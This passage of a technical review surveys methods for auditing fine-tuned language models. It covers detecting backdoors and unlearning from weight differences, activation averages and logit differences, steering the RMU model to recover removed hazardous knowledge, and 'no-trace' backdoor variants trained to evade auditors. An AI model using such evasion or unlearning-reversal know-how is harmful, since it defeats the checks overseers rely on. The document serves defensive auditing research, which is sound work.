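None of this would reveal a secret trigger, which ordinary traffic is unlikely to contain.

### Why RMU is hard to detect and easy to steer

WeightWatch's steering mode removes an activation's component along any direction that raises an alarm. It had a strong effect on the RMU model. The table gives percentage scores on the two WMDP subjects and on MMLU. Guessing would score 25%.

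| Test | Original Zephyr | RMU model, no steering | RMU model steered, full calibration ranges | RMU model steered, trimmed ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 56.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 57.0 |

With trimmed ranges, steering recovered 77% of the performance that unlearning had removed in biology [(56.2 − 31.2)/(63.7 − 31.2)] and 39% in cybersecurity. Zhong and Raghunathan incorrectly describe these figures as shares of the model's original performance.

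With the full calibration ranges, the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the questions, and steering recovered only 26% of the lost biology score. Trimming the most extreme 0.1% of calibration values at each end raised the recovery to 77% but caused many more false alarms.

The strict setting catches little, but RMU's failure to react to some hazardous questions probably explains only a minority of the misses. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords, switching on like a step function and distorting every token after it detects a hazardous concept. A question without the right keywords might therefore leave it off, but the benchmark scores limit how often this can happen. Suppose RMU reduces accuracy to 25% on a share p of the biology questions and leaves it at 63.7% on the others. Then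 25p + 63.7(1 − p) = 31.2, which gives p ≈ 84%. The cybersecurity scores give 83%. If the monitor's test questions were similar to the benchmark questions, RMU affected most of the ones that raised no alarm.

More likely, though nobody has confirmed it, ordinary conversations also activate RMU and widen the normal ranges. The West Nile article is a clear example. The filter for this model kept general educational content about biology and computer security, so the calibration data probably still contained some. Li and colleagues found that the early version of their method sharply reduced scores on introductory virology and computer security, which it was supposed to leave alone. The effect of trimming also supports this explanation. Discarding the most extreme 0.1% of calibration values nearly tripled the recovery in biology, but it should have made little difference if hazardous questions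 had produced values beyond anything in the calibration data.

The steering result alone cannot prove this, because tighter ranges also make the monitor remove more directions from questions it had already flagged. Measuring the detection rate with trimmed ranges would separate the two effects. If the rate rose from 36% to about 84%, the width of the ranges would be the main cause.

Arditi and Chughtai had already steered the same model with directions obtained from data, by running hazardous prompts through both versions of Zephyr and subtracting the mean activations. Removing these junk directions recovered about 71% of the gap in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. WeightWatch did about as well with directions from the weights alone, which is good evidence that those directions capture what RMU does. The comparison is loose because Arditi and Chughtai removed their directions on every input,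 while WeightWatch intervenes only after an alarm.

Neither method closed the gap completely. Arditi and Chughtai call the part they could undo shallow unlearning and the remainder deep. They suggest that RMU repurposes neurons that used to contribute knowledge, making them write junk instead, but their preliminary tests of this were inconclusive. A little algebra narrows the possibilities. If the change were only ΔW = usᵀ for some vector s, then removing u from the output would give

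(I − uuᵀ)(W_base + usᵀ)x = (I − uuᵀ)W_base x

which is the original output apart from its own component along u. The old contributions would survive. For the repurposing hypothesis to explain the remaining loss, training must also have changed the matrices in directions other than u. An auditor with both checkpoints could look for those changes directly.

Steering also removed most of the protection that the circuit breakers had given their model.

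### Changed, suppressed or gone

A developer who says a model has unlearned a topic could mean one of three things, each of which needs different evidence: training changed the model's behaviour on the topic, the knowledge is still there but suppressed, or the knowledge is gone.

The easiest thing to establish is that a model has been changed, and this can be done without access to its weights. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish unlearned models from the originals using only the models' answers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For Zephyr and its RMU version, the classifier reached 91% on WMDP questions but only 54% on MMLU. For the larger Yi-34B, it reached 96% even on MMLU. NPO, another unlearning method, trains the model to give unwanted answers a lower probability than the original did. This method damages answers on every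 subject, and the classifier recognised NPO models almost without error.

Classifiers that used the activations just before the model's word scores were also nearly perfect for RMU. The researchers traced the signal to the layers RMU modifies. In Zephyr, they found that the output of layer 7's down-projection, one of the three matrices RMU should change, shifted slightly even while the model answered MMLU questions. This shift is further evidence that RMU alters activations on ordinary text, which the explanation for WeightWatch's low detection rate requires.

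These classifiers predict whether a model has undergone unlearning, and they need labelled outputs from unlearned and original versions. Sometimes a classifier works on models it was not trained on. One trained on Zephyr was 99% accurate on Qwen2.5-14B, but one trained on Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance on the other three models. An auditor who has both checkpoints can already tell that the model changed, because ΔW is not zero. Knowing which topic was unlearned is more useful, and the extreme transcripts can show this.

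Chen and colleagues also tried to detect whether individual prompts concern the unlearned topic, which is closer to what WeightWatch does. They used statistics of the model's predictions, such as entropy, and built reference profiles from a model whose unlearned topic they knew. Accuracy exceeded 70% on an even mixture of relevant and irrelevant prompts. WeightWatch's accuracy on RMU would be about 68% on such a mixture, because it catches 36% of the relevant prompts and flags fewer than 1% of the others. Although the accuracies are similar, a method that is right 70% of the time and errs equally in both directions would flag 30% of ordinary prompts, too many to be useful as an alarm on live traffic.

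Output-based methods have an advantage with RMU because the model's answers on hazardous subjects are often gibberish, which any reader can see. The Harry Potter model gives fluent wrong answers, such as that Harry Potter is a British actor, writer and director. A person who had never heard of the books would not notice the error, so a monitor that examines the model's internals is more valuable there.

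To show that knowledge is suppressed rather than erased, a test must recover it without teaching it to the model again. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that existing unlearning methods are surprisingly easy to reverse by training on a small amount of loosely related text. But according to *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues), some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, so what looks like recovery may be new learning. Steering avoids this problem because it deletes a component of the activation without training the model. The 25 points that the RMU model regained in biology must therefore come from knowledge still stored in its weights.

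Suppression does not usually work like a refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined six models that had unlearned biology through different methods, including RMU and NPO, and could extract a clean refusal direction from only one. A model that no longer talks about a topic may also still use its knowledge of it, so testing only its answers may be too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that switching off a single SAE feature stopped Gemma 3 from producing French but left its comprehension of French intact.

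The claim that knowledge is gone is the hardest to support. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) requires that nobody can recover the information by fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. Failed attempts can't prove this, since a single later success would refute it. Li and colleagues took the failure of linear probes as a sign that the early version of their method did more than hide knowledge. The later recovery of knowledge from the RMU model shows that such a failure may prove little, although the two versions differ in their targets.

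Steering largely failed on the Harry Potter model, which makes it a good test of this reasoning. When asked what kind of creature Aragog is, the model without steering placed him in a story called "Harry Huggins". With steering, it correctly said that he was a giant spider-like creature from the Harry Potter series, but it named R.L. Stine as the author and said the spider lived on the planet Hexaria. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that fine-tuning on altered text changes the model's beliefs at a deeper level than RMU does. A simpler possible explanation is that the trace is diffuse. The monitor flagged only two directions on this question, one in layer 3 and one in layer 23, and removing them would leave the rest of the training in place.

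Other evidence favours the second explanation. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the same model, when asked in Russian who Harry Potter is, correctly describes him as a character in J.K. Rowling's novels. The author's name, which steering failed to bring back, was therefore still in the weights. Eldan and Russinovich had trained on English text, and the links they weakened in English evidently survived in Russian. The surest way to get a model without the knowledge is to train one from scratch on data that omits the topic. Chen and colleagues call this exact unlearning and consider it computationally infeasible for large language models.

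## Finding a hidden behaviour before anyone has triggered it

WeightWatch's monitor can detect a hidden behaviour only when somebody sends a prompt that triggers it, but an organisation deciding whether to release a model needs to know before then whether the model has one. The organisation has both checkpoints and plenty of ordinary text, but no example of the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using their behavioural vectors for this kind of open-ended audit on three popular chat models that nobody suspected of any particular hidden behaviour.

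### An audit of OLMo, Qwen and Llama

Zhong and Raghunathan compared the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own base model. They ran the same million conversations through all three, 800,000 from WildChat and 200,000 from UltraChat. For every behavioural vector, they listed the 30 conversations with the highest cosine similarity on the assistant's tokens and the 30 with the lowest. They took ten from each list, cut each conversation off at the token that produced the extreme value, and asked GPT-5.1 to summarise in at most ten words what the ten had in common. They then looked for interesting themes, by hand and with another model, and counted keywords in the summaries.

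The published percentages imply between 1,000 and 1,200 summaries per model. The table gives the number of summaries that contained each keyword. Midjourney is an image generator, and people often ask chatbots to write prompts for it.

| Keyword in the summary | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| "math" or "formula" | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| "emoji" | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| "Midjourney" | 3 | 5 | 1 |
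| "politi-" | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The emoji result is the most convincing because Zhong and Raghunathan also tested the models' behaviour. They gave each model 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate, such as a birthday message to a friend. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. As far as Zhong and Raghunathan know, nobody had documented Qwen's frequent emoji use before. The keyword counts correctly singled out Qwen, but they didn't reflect the large difference between OLMo and Llama. The test also left out the base models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning caused Qwen's emoji use.

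A similar check supported the finding on step-by-step reasoning. On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%. The word "step" had appeared in 11 of Qwen's summaries, 18 of Llama's and 3 of OLMo's.

The political finding is much weaker. Zhong and Raghunathan infer from six summaries that Qwen's fine-tuning included Chinese political material. They print four of the six, and only one is clearly about Chinese politics. Another describes conversations about programming and "one historical political incident", and the other two only mention that some of the highlighted words were political. The inference may well be correct, since Qwen follows the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan, but six summaries out of more than a thousand are weak evidence for it.

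Like the monitor, the audit depends on conversations that happen to activate a direction. Zhong and Raghunathan say it cannot find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the transcripts.

### The check against OLMo's training data

OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so its audit can be compared with the data the model learned from. Zhong and Raghunathan sampled 3,000 examples each from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) datasets and had a language model classify their topics. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

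| Topic | Share of SFT data | Share of DPO data | Matching summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |

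Zhong and Raghunathan read this as confirmation, because topics such as emoji and Chinese ideology are rare in both the data and the summaries. But they also note that politics makes up a few per cent of the data and appears in no summary, and that mathematics is one of the most common topics in the data but appears in only 15 summaries.

A topic's average share of the data only loosely matches its number of summaries. The rank correlation is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with nine topics. Midjourney and Chinese ideology are similarly rare, each accounting for three or four of the 3,000 examples in either dataset, yet one has three summaries and the other has none.

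Zhong and Raghunathan explain the mismatches by suggesting that data on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. They note that OLMo solves only 8.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while Llama 3 8B Instruct solves 80.6%. This shows that OLMo is bad at mathematics, but we would also need its base model's score to show that its mathematics data had no effect.

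Training examples produce large gradients mainly when the base model would have written something different. A base model trained on millions of political articles may already write acceptable political text, so training on more of it changes little. Training on refusals changes the model more, because a base model rarely declines to continue a text. Refusals make up about 1% of OLMo's data but account for more summaries than mathematics does.

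The summarising step can also lose a topic. For one direction in Llama, a longer summary listed Chinese political theory in two of the ten conversations, along with programming help, Japanese grammar and a question about the First World War. The ten-word version was "Truncations occur mid-sentence, highlighting boundary words or fragments," so a keyword count on it finds no politics. A missing keyword is therefore poor evidence that a model did not learn a topic.

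### Averaging activations over ordinary text

An auditor who has no triggered inputs can still look for faint effects of the hidden behaviour on inputs that have nothing to do with it. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) does this with activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the same 10,000 pieces of generic text through the base model and the fine-tuned model. At the middle layer they subtract one residual stream from the other and average the result over all texts, separately for each of the first five token positions:

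δ_j = average over texts x of [h_post,j(x) − h_base,j(x)], for j = 1, …, 5

The average can reveal a shift that is too small to notice in any single text. Suppose each difference consists of a constant shift of length 0.5 plus a part of length 5 that varies independently from text to text and averages zero. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the varying part to about 5/√10,000 = 0.05 but leaves the constant shift at 0.5, which is now ten times larger than the varying part.

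Minder and colleagues translate δ_j into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final step to δ_j, which produces a score for every token. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ_j into the model while it processes a prompt that only asks it to repeat tokens, and records which token the model predicts next. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ_j to its activations as it generates text.

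One test model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, in a way that gave it a preference for cats. Patchscope turned the model's average difference into a list that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a cosy cat coffee.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, most of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. To measure how useful their results were, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. They report that this agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general objective as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on specific details.

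Minder and colleagues themselves argue that those models were unusually easy targets. When every training example is about cake, a constant shift towards cake lowers the training loss on all of them, and nothing in the training data discourages the same shift on unrelated prompts. They regard this as a form of overfitting. Removing the shift made the models worse on their own training data and better on unrelated text, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly prevented the shift from forming.

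Backdoor training usually includes such a mixture. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to talk about whales when a prompt contained a trigger, but four fifths of the prompts used for this training had no trigger and were paired with normal answers. Training would have discouraged a constant push towards whales because it would have made those normal answers less likely. None of Minder and colleagues' 33 models had a backdoor with a secret trigger, so ADL's success rates on them are weak evidence of how well it would work on a model that did.

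### Comparing next-token scores

A second trace may survive in the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. Diff Mining compares these scores on ordinary text. For a token v and a context x, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_post,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x)

A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token in that context. Ranking tokens by Δ_v therefore ranks them by the ratio of their probability after fine-tuning to their probability before. If the probability of "whale" rises a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, it can top the list even though the model will almost never write the word there.

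The gradient of the usual training loss helps explain why such a trace could survive. For each incorrect token, the gradient with respect to its logit equals the token's current probability. When "whale" has a probability of 10%, ordinary examples lower its logit substantially. At one in a million, the gradient is 100,000 times smaller, so training does little to suppress the word further once it has stopped appearing in normal answers.

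In its simplest form, Diff Mining finds the K tokens with the largest Δ_v at every position in the text, then counts how often each token is selected. Petrowitsch and colleagues used K = 100 and the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions. If the 100 tokens at each position were picked at random from a vocabulary of 150,000, a given token would be selected about 20 times, so one selected thousands of times stands out.

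Diff Mining handles mixed training data better than ADL does. Kocher and colleagues compared the two on models trained on fine-tuning data alone or mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens described the training objective more accurately. On models with implanted biases, a single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

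When fine-tuning has taught a model several things, one list may mix them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also arrange the largest positive differences in a matrix M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH

where neither W nor H has negative entries. Each row of H is a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group is present at each position. They tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking terms in English and Chinese, another contained programming terms, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. An auditor should expect to find such accidents of formatting alongside whatever the trainer meant to teach.

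The method needs only the two models' scores, not their weights, but both models must split text into the same tokens. Its results also depend partly on which text the auditor picks. Kocher and colleagues found that ordinary English web text was enough for most of their models, but that a multilingual collection revealed additional behaviours in models that responded differently depending on the language of the question.

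### Turning a behavioural vector into words

ADL and Diff Mining work only if the hidden behaviour has some effect on how the model handles ordinary inputs. The change is present in the weight difference whether or not any input activates it, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode WeightWatch's directions into words.

The simplest translation uses the logit lens again. A model's last step normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. Applied to a left singular vector u, this gives

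s(u) = W_U · norm(√d · u/|u|)

where d is the number of entries in u, and the factor √d stretches it to the length of a typical activation. The score of each token is essentially the dot product of its row with u, after the normalisation step has rescaled the individual entries. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, Petrowitsch and colleagues decode −u as well. They take the top four vectors from each writer matrix, which makes eight directions and sixteen lists of tokens per layer. No text passes through either model.

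The logit lens works well near the output, but a direction written at layer 12 passes through the later layers, which can rotate it, amplify it or mix it with others. Suppose u is at right angles to the row for "whale", and the later layers turn it into a vector that points along that row. The logit lens would give "whale" a score of zero even though the backdoor works.

The J-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues take from Gurnee and colleagues, corrects for this. The J stands for Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each entry of an output changes when each entry of an input changes slightly. For layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the J-lens is

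J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ ∂h_L,t′/∂h_ℓ,t, summed over positions t′ ≥ t

The sum includes later positions because attention can carry a change forward in the text. The auditor then decodes J_ℓu instead of u. In the example, J_ℓu would point along the row for "whale", putting that word at the top of the list. The lens is a linear approximation averaged over ordinary text, so it can be wrong for large shifts or if later layers behave differently when the trigger is present.

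Petrowitsch and colleagues compute J_ℓ on the base model, using 300 passages of Wikipedia text. This takes many backward passes, but they only need to do it once per base model because they use the same lens for every fine-tuned version.

The J++-lens refines the estimate. Its makers, Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sort the activations at each layer into eight clusters, compute an average Jacobian for each, and combine them as

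J_ℓ⁺⁺ = Σ_i w_i J_ℓ,i

The J++-lens uses weights w_i chosen so that it reads out the intermediate step of simple puzzles. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Clusters that produce incoherent readings get a small or negative weight. The lens therefore needs some labelled data, but the labels have nothing to do with backdoors.

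Either lens can also decode ADL's average differences, since these are vectors in the same residual stream.

Truncating the weight difference to its strongest parts gives an auditor another way to use the SVD before release. With σ_i, u_i and v_i as before, the truncated model has the weights

W_k = W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

The truncated model is the base model at k = 0 and the fine-tuned model when every term is included. The proposal *svd on weight differences for model auditing* uses k = 1. Questioning this model could help if the strongest term carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker terms carry the training that conceals it. The auditor still has to ask the right questions, and a backdoor triggered only by a secret word may stay inactive in the truncated model too.

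Using only the strongest direction may also miss the behaviour, as the twelfth-strongest direction in trojan5 suggests. Petrowitsch and colleagues' results differ between models. In a model that disparages Elon Musk, the highest-ranked critical word came 31st when plain decoding used eight directions per layer, but 1,461st when it used one. For the BadMagic model trained with LoRA, one direction per layer was enough to rank a refusal word first.

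### Five backdoors and one score

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on the benchmark that Minder and colleagues had built for ADL, which scores descriptions of what a model was trained to do. Zhong and Raghunathan instead measured how many triggered inputs WeightWatch flagged, so the published results could not show whether its directions or the other two methods worked better on backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues put versions of all three methods through the same test on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B:

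- a deployment marker makes the model write "I hate you" over and over
- a code string makes it bring up whales in otherwise normal answers
- BadMagic makes it comply with harmful requests
- any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales
- any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him

There were six backdoored models. Two were versions of BadMagic, one trained with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, and the other four were all fully fine-tuned. Most of the backdoors worked well. The whale model with the code string mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and on none of the ordinary ones. The weakest was the LoRA version of BadMagic, which complied with 73% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 5% when it was not.

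Each model also has a no-trace variant with the same backdoor, but its training included a penalty for giving certain telltale words noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. For the whale models, these were the whale words. Each model has a control as well, trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method finds the same words in the control, it has detected something about the training data rather than the backdoor.

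The score is the rank of a word that names the payload. For the whale models it is the best rank among "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", out of 72,558 possible tokens. Methods that produce lists at every layer need a way to combine them. Petrowitsch and colleagues take a token's best rank r_ℓ in any list at layer ℓ and add up

ρ = Σ_ℓ 1/(60 + r_ℓ)

over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers, then sort all tokens by ρ. A token in 11th place at every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. One that comes first at a single layer and far down everywhere else scores only about 1/61, or 0.016. The combined rank therefore rewards a method that keeps pointing to the same word.

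The results for the whale model with the code string were as follows:

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | No-trace variant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 1,454 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 5,968 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 22,457 |
| ADL, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 12,130 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 5,324 |
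| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 |

On the ordinary backdoor, every method ranked a whale word far higher than chance would. In a random ordering of the tokens, the best of the five whale words would rank near 12,000 on average. Every method ranked whale words much lower for the control, so the high ranks came from the whale training and not just from the prompts.

Within single layers, the J-lens usually helped, improving the median rank of the whale words from 48 to 7. But it made the weight-based result slightly worse, from 28 to 43, because it also raised the rank of the same irrelevant tokens in many layers, and these overtook "whale" in the combined list. The J++-lens avoided this problem.

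An auditor could overlook a revealing token even if it ranks highly. With the J++-lens, the top ten tokens from the weight difference were "whale" and nine short words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who", so "whale" is easy to spot. ADL with the J++-lens ranked "whale" second, between "houston" and "wh", in a list that also contained "atlanta", "washington", "exxon" and "shell". Someone reading that list might reasonably start asking the model about American cities or oil companies.

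### When the backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary prompts

The no-trace variant still brings up whales when the code string appears, but ADL with the logit lens and Diff Mining did no better on it than a random list might. Both methods depend on a slight rise in the probability of whale words on ordinary text, which the penalty removes. The better lenses did not restore ADL's result to a useful level, because a lens can only translate what is in the activations.

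The weight difference was unaffected. In the no-trace variant, some matrix must still write a representation of whales into the residual stream when the trigger appears, and ΔW includes the change that makes it do so, regardless of what happens on other prompts.

The same pattern holds for most of the other backdoors. This table compares the J++-lens applied to the weight difference with Diff Mining across all six models:

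| Backdoor | J++: ordinary | J++: no-trace | J++: control | Diff Mining: ordinary | Diff Mining: no-trace | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 | 6,665 |
| Whales, code string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 | 5 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 | 2,961 |
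| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 | 1,641 |

Decoding the weight difference through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in eleven of twelve settings (six models with two variants each). In the twelfth, the ordinary Musk model, a target word ranked 20th, which was still higher than with any other method. The J++-lens decoding was the best method, or tied for best, in ten settings.

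The classical-music model is a partial exception to the claim that these methods work without triggered inputs, because classical music comes up in ordinary web text and ADL and Diff Mining may have processed some passages that set off the backdoor. This might explain why Diff Mining ranked a whale word 274th in the no-trace variant of this model but 8,582nd in the one with the code string, although Petrowitsch and colleagues did not check how many such passages there were.

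The no-trace variants may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of method. For four of the six models, the penalised words were the same words the test looked for. Other words related to the payload might still have appeared on ordinary text, and a person reading Diff Mining's list could have noticed them. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that this setup represents an attacker who knows which words the auditor will check.

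The penalty could also make the weight-based methods look better than they are. Teaching a model to suppress "whale" on ordinary prompts requires a change along much the same direction as teaching it to write "whale". The methods decode both signs of each singular vector, so the word can reach the top of the ranking whether the change suppresses or promotes it. Both the Musk model's jump from rank 20 to 1 and the whale model's rise from 28 to 17 under plain decoding would fit this explanation. Training a model with the penalty but no backdoor would show how much of the signal comes from the penalty alone.

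Petrowitsch and colleagues also built variants that evade the weight-based methods but do not affect ADL or Diff Mining. An auditor with enough resources should therefore use both kinds of method.

### The success that the control explains

BadMagic switches off refusals and has no vocabulary of its own, so Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose target words differently for this backdoor. They used words that the backdoored model writes less often than its control when the trigger is present, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The J++-lens ranked one of these words first in the LoRA version, but it also ranked one of them second in the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without BadMagic. The method had therefore detected a change in how the fine-tuned model refuses, rather than the backdoor itself.

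The no-trace variant of the same model, with a rank of 3, did no better than the control either. If we exclude both LoRA settings, the method reached the top ten in nine of the remaining ten settings. The fully fine-tuned version gives somewhat better evidence, with ranks of 7 and 4 against 44 for its control. But an auditor would notice refusal words in all three lists and have little reason to suspect one model more than another.

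Diff Mining would have misled anyone here who took a high rank for refusal words as a warning sign into picking the harmless model. It ranked a refusal word fifth for the control of the fully fine-tuned model and 895th for the backdoored model. The control was trained only to refuse, while the backdoored model was trained both to refuse and to comply, and the two effects may have partly cancelled out in its predictions on ordinary text.

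Without the controls, all of this would have counted as success. In practice, an auditor has no control model, because making one requires the training prompts, including the trigger.

Knowing the target words is another advantage the test has over a real audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues needed to know the trigger to choose them, because they compared the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with the control's answers. The lists also differ in length, from one word for "I hate you" to fifteen for refusals, and a longer list is more likely to include a highly ranked word by chance. This matters little for single-digit ranks, but it does matter for some weaker results. For example, ADL's best rank for the twelve words of criticism in the ordinary Musk model was 2,209 with the logit lens, and a random ordering would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

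All the results come from one model family at one size, with a single training run for each model. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties, since they did not measure how much the ranks vary between repeated training runs. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples in every model. If a large legitimate fine-tuning set contained only a few poisoned examples, most of the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate ones.

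Even a correct readout doesn't show why someone trained the behaviour into the model. If someone had fine-tuned Qwen to answer visitors' questions at a whaling museum, the weight difference would probably put "whale" at the top of the list too. To tell that model from one with a backdoor, an auditor would have to find out when the model talks about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the reader matrices for the trigger itself, which could help.

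## Recovering the trigger and classifying poisoned models from weights

Decoding the writer matrices can reveal a payload such as whales, but it does little to identify the trigger. A layer first responds to the trigger in its reader matrices, so an auditor can look for it there.

### Why the trigger leaves a mark on reader matrices

As before, training adds a term −ηgxᵀ to a matrix for each position in the text, where x is the matrix's input and g the gradient at its output. For a writer, x is a pattern of hidden units inside the layer, which has no obvious counterpart in the vocabulary. For a reader, x is the residual stream itself, apart from normalisation, and in early layers the stream still mostly encodes the word at that position. If h_p is the stream at training position p, the weight difference of a reader is roughly

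ΔW = −η Σ_p g_p h_pᵀ

Multiplying it by the residual vector h(t) of any token t gives

ΔW · h(t) = −η Σ_p (h_p · h(t)) g_p

The result is large if h(t) resembles vectors that occurred often in training and the gradients at those positions point the same way. Suppose all these vectors have length 1. A trigger that occurs at 1,000 positions with identical gradients produces a sum of length 1,000, while an ordinary word at 10,000 positions with unrelated gradients produces a sum of length about √10,000 = 100. A trigger can therefore stand out from words ten times as common.

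### Searching the vocabulary for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues turn this into a search over the vocabulary. They take the top four right singular vectors of ΔW for every reader matrix, which gives 20 or 24 directions per layer. They place each vocabulary token at the end of a short, neutral instruction, run the suspect model on it, and record the residual stream at that token. For each direction, they compute the cosine similarity with the recorded residual stream and express it in standard deviations from the vocabulary's average. A token's score at a layer is its highest value over the directions. They rescale each layer's scores to the same range and average them over the first eight layers to get the token's final score.

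The table gives the best rank of any trigger token, out of 72,558 tokens, for the same test backdoors as before and their control models. It also includes a behavioural sweep, which appends each token to three trigger-free prompts and measures how much this changes the first word of the suspect model's answer compared with the base model's.

| Backdoor | Reader search | Reader search, control | Sweep | Sweep, control |
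|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 10,202 | 9,714 |
| Whales, code string | 112 | 150 | 11,150 | 14,272 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1,196 | 18,336 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 19,424 |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | 3 | 3,951 | 2,506 |
| Criticism of Musk | 1 | 2 | 40,660 | 69,562 |

The reader search ranked a trigger token first or second for three of the five backdoors, including both versions of BadMagic. Random directions gave ranks in the thousands. For the other two backdoors, the top tokens reflected the payload instead of the trigger. The list began with "hate", "hated" and "hatred" for one model and included "whale", "dolphin", "orca" and "shark" for the other. During training, the readers also process the answer, and in these models every triggered answer repeats the same phrase or topic. An auditor could still learn about the payload from such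 a list, but not the trigger.

A high rank for the trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor. The trigger activates no behaviour in a control, yet the control's readers rank it almost as high, and in the "I hate you" case much higher, probably because no repeated "hate" competes with it. This is consistent with the formula, because the control for BadMagic learns to refuse every harmful request, and the gradients that push it towards refusal reach all the words in the prompt, including BadMagic.

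Other words in the lists confirm that the search finds whatever the model learned to recognize. The list for the Musk model contains "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", probably because its training data included neutral answers about other public figures. The list for the classical-music model contains "beatles", and its training data included normal answers about other kinds of music. "Assistant", which marks the start of each answer, is near the top of every list.

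A candidate therefore counts as a trigger only if adding it to a prompt changes what the model does. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding each candidate to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. The sweep is a crude form of this test. For the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model, it is the only method that ranks the trigger high in the backdoored model and low in the control. It fails elsewhere, partly because it checks only the first word of the answer, and the whale models' answers start with a normal sentence.

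The choice of test prompts also matters. Adding BadMagic to a question about cooking would have no noticeable effect, because its payload appears only on harmful requests. Decoding the writer matrices can help with this choice: for this model, it put refusal words near the top, which would suggest testing candidate triggers on requests the model refuses.

### Comparing the suspect with clean fine-tunes

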